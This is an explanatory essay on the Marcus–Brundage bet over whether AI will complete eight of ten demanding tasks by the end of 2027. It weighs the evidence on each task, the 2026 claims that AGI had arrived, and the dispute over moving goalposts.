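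Marcus found an opponent in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected much faster progress than Marcus did. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage breaks even if the probability p of eight successes satisfies

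2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91 percent. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. They have to judge whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, so AI could get credit for a task that no company had attempted. The suggested budget is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, because people also practise before they write a screenplay, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

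The list has four tasks that ordinary adults can do, two for experts and four at the limits of what the most capable people can do. AI must complete at least eight of the ten. Three of the hardest tasks involve books, screenplays and scientific discoveries that deserve major prizes. AI must complete at least one of these three, and if it completes only one, it must also complete the other seven tasks on the list.

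### Films, novels, obituaries and games

For the film task, an AI has to watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented details. A transcript isn't enough, since a twist may depend on a glance or something in the background. Marcus first proposed a test like this in 2014. The best models can process video, but most of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading what they saw, and they could make many such mistakes over a two-hour film. A convincing test would use an unreleased film, and an audience to show where people laugh.

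AI is probably closer to passing the task on novels, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, answered almost 80 percent of SagaScale's questions about whole books. At the end of 2025, Jessica Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass this task, but not four of the ten tasks.

The biographies and obituaries have to match those in *The New York Times* for length and quality, with no obvious inventions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to guess, which is a bad sign, although a model writing an obituary could look things up. If an obituary contains 40 facts, even a model that gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently, will write only about two thirds of its obituaries without errors (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The biographies and obituaries also have to be engaging, and Planned Obsolescence describes AI agents' writing as still poor.

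The game task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after several months and about 112,000 steps. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which by Planned Obsolescence's estimate isn't far from what a ten-year-old would need.

Planned Obsolescence also argues that Claude learned more efficiently than a child would. It estimates that a child's brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, so fifty hours of a child's play would take as much computing as processing 450 million tokens. But the comparison leaves out the model's training, which probably included many Pokémon guides.

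ARC-AGI-3's games avoid that problem because their makers kept them private. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of them, but they are small, and agents still have trouble with larger games. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 runs two levels up. The bet requires only the basics, so AI may already be good enough, depending on how strictly the judges interpret "almost any".

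### Legal briefs and software

Legal briefs have to be cogent and persuasive and must not cite invented cases. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that legal research tools sold by two leading publishers gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Those products are now old, and invented cases are one of the easier faults to prevent, since a program can look up every citation in a database. Real cases that don't support the argument are harder to catch. The judges will also have to decide what counts as persuasive, perhaps by asking lawyers to compare briefs without knowing who wrote them.

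For the software task, the best evidence is the rebuilt version of gotree, which failed only one of its tests. The bet keeps Marcus's original wording, including "reliably", "bug-free" and the reference to a non-expert user, so the doubts raised about that wording in 2022 still apply.

### Books, screenplays, discoveries and proofs

AI has to write books and screenplays good enough for a Pulitzer Prize or an Oscar, with little or no human involvement. There is little sign of this yet. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence judged that AI clearly couldn't make a text adventure as good as the much-admired *Counterfeit Monkey* from a one-paragraph description, and that it hadn't yet made a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival film. Both are smaller jobs than writing a prize-winning book, although a film also needs convincing pictures.

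The bet's scientific discovery task, which requires work that would shift a paradigm and deserve a Nobel Prize, looks more promising. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is another candidate, because one of Anthropic's models found the main algorithm without human input.

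The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since there is no Nobel Prize for it. If they accept it, a mathematical discovery may be the first prize-level task that AI does, because discoveries in biology or physics usually also need experiments, which take time and can't be checked by a program like Lean.

AI also looks close to being able to translate published proofs. After the bet began, the mathematician Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis discussed how to make the task fairer, and the bettors added an easier version. It uses only proofs that depend on material already in formal libraries, or can be traced back to it with limited extra reading. AI would have to translate 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right.

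That pass mark is strict. A model would need to translate each one correctly with probability 0.995 to have a 90 percent chance of getting all 20 right. In OpenAI's October release, about 87 percent of the Lean files examined stated the right theorem, and at that rate a model would have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 20 right. But those translations may have been unfinished, so a model that worked on each paper until the translation was finished should do much better.

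Nobody has given a verdict on the bet. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the outcome, and nobody seems to have tested AI on most of the tasks as the bet describes them. AI looks closest to succeeding at the tasks involving proofs, novels, software and games. Brundage could still win, but only if AI does almost everything on the list within just over a year, including at least one task that few people could ever do.

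### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, usually gets the credit for a test in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, identify the coffee maker, find coffee, water and a mug, and then operate a coffee maker it may never have seen. Most adults could do this. Marcus and Davis had this test in mind when they included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen on their 2022 list.

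Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That is reasonable if AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, since a cook who breaks an arm still knows how to cook. But leaving them out removes a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Much of the difficulty is cognitive, such as recognising an unfamiliar appliance or noticing that a mug is dirty.

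Robots are well behind software here. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes they hadn't seen in training, for example by putting dishes in the sink. They didn't always succeed, and cooking a meal takes many more steps. Marcus predicted that in 2026 humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". Demonstrations are weak evidence that a robot could pass Wozniak's test, because the company picks the home, the job and which attempt to show. A better test would send a robot to 100 homes chosen at random and count the homes where it makes a cup of coffee. GPT-6 Astra's high scores don't help predict the result, since they come from tests of operating computers.

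### September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had any contractual effect, though it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

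Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", but didn't define the term. In March he had used it for an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

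The consultancy Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived, but it used a much lower standard, which it had published in August 2025. The standard's lowest level requires software to learn new skills, work with people and build its own tools, all under close supervision. Forrester thought Astra only just qualified, because it doesn't retain what it learns from one session to the next. Many people would call such a system a useful assistant rather than AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*).

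In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found strong scores in several areas and much weaker ones in others. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The only evidence for Turing's game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests.

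The AGI Society also pointed out that several systems may be able to do between them what no single one can do alone. A more capable internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so Astra gets no credit for the proof. The same applies to any list of tasks. Suppose one model can do four of Marcus and Brundage's tasks and a different model can do another four. Together they can do eight, but each can do only half of what the bet requires.

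This matters less than it did in the days of Deep Blue, because the leading models have broadly similar abilities and a company could put several behind one interface. But the most impressive results of 2026 came from different companies' models, run with different harnesses and very different amounts of computing. To show generality, someone would have to test one model, with a fixed set-up, on the whole list.

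Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates instead. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10 percent a year would push them to around 10 percent, and Roytburg reports that they are nowhere near that. This shows that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they could be wrong, as most forecasters were about mathematics. AGI could also exist for some time before it changed the economy. Halperin got more direct evidence when he had GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

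### The argument over goalposts

People who think AGI is close often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, or asking for something harder whenever a machine does what the critics said it couldn't. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made this complaint in 2023. He defined AGI as a system that performs better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and said that some people now set a standard that most humans wouldn't meet.

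Marcus replied that Legg was the one who had moved the goalposts. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had proposed a definition that required resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to human intelligence, and he says it was uncontroversial at the time. In his view, beating most untrained people most of the time is a lower standard. He compared accepting it to buying a calculator that was merely better at sums than the average person.

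Forrester makes the same accusation against Marcus. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which hardly any well-educated adult can do. The bet is older than both the definition and Astra, which partly clears Marcus because he can't have invented the tasks to explain Astra away.

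Still, Marcus's standard rose between the two bets. The first required AI to do three tasks out of five. The second required eight out of ten and added prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries. Marcus and Brundage say they drew partly on an earlier proposal about matching leading humans, which goes beyond AGI as most people define it. Under the 2022 terms, AI could win with just the tasks on novels, software and proofs. It is close on all three and has until 2029, so Marcus may well lose the 2022 bet, which Musk didn't take, but win the one against Brundage.

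In 2020 Marcus also published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 later got most of them right. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 got most of those right. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* took the early part of this record as a sign that later versions would soon fix such flaws. Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

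New questions of the same kind would help to settle this. If developers had fixed only the published examples, the latest models would fail new ones as often as earlier models did. If the models had learned the underlying skill, failures would become rare and harder to find. The second result is much closer to what has happened with the kinds of question on Marcus's early lists.

Critics can fairly reply that some successes did show that a task was a poor test. Hofstadter, for example, was right to change his mind about chess. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI is here are repeating the old mistake of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. An example from late 2026 fits their argument well. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that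 GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

A critic who drops a test after a machine passes it may be making excuses, depending on what else the machine can do. If it fails at the things people thought the test required, as Deep Blue did, the critic is right to drop the test. If it also does well at many other tasks nobody prepared it for, and the critic had never said the test wouldn't be enough, it is fair to accuse the critic of moving the goalposts. The models of 2026 are much harder to dismiss than Deep Blue, because the same models prove theorems, write software and learn unfamiliar games. But Halperin's playlists and Mowshowitz's complaint are the kind of evidence critics need. Critics would have a stronger case if they measured such failures across many ordinary jobs and compared the models with people doing the same jobs.

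Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term is too vague to refer to any particular technology, and that its definitions mostly suit the interests of whoever offers them. OpenAI's charter, for example, mentions outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. If Hanna and Bender are right, no test can show whether AGI has arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, similarly told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against.

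The reaction to Astra gives Hanna and Bender some support. Brockman, Forrester, ARC Prize and Marcus all knew the model's scores, and they disagreed mainly about what to call it. If one system met all the serious definitions within a short time, that would count against Hanna and Bender, because the differences between the definitions would then hardly matter. Their objection also has less force against the bet, because the judges can decide whether an obituary is good enough for *The New York Times* without agreeing on what AGI means, though they may find the decision hard.
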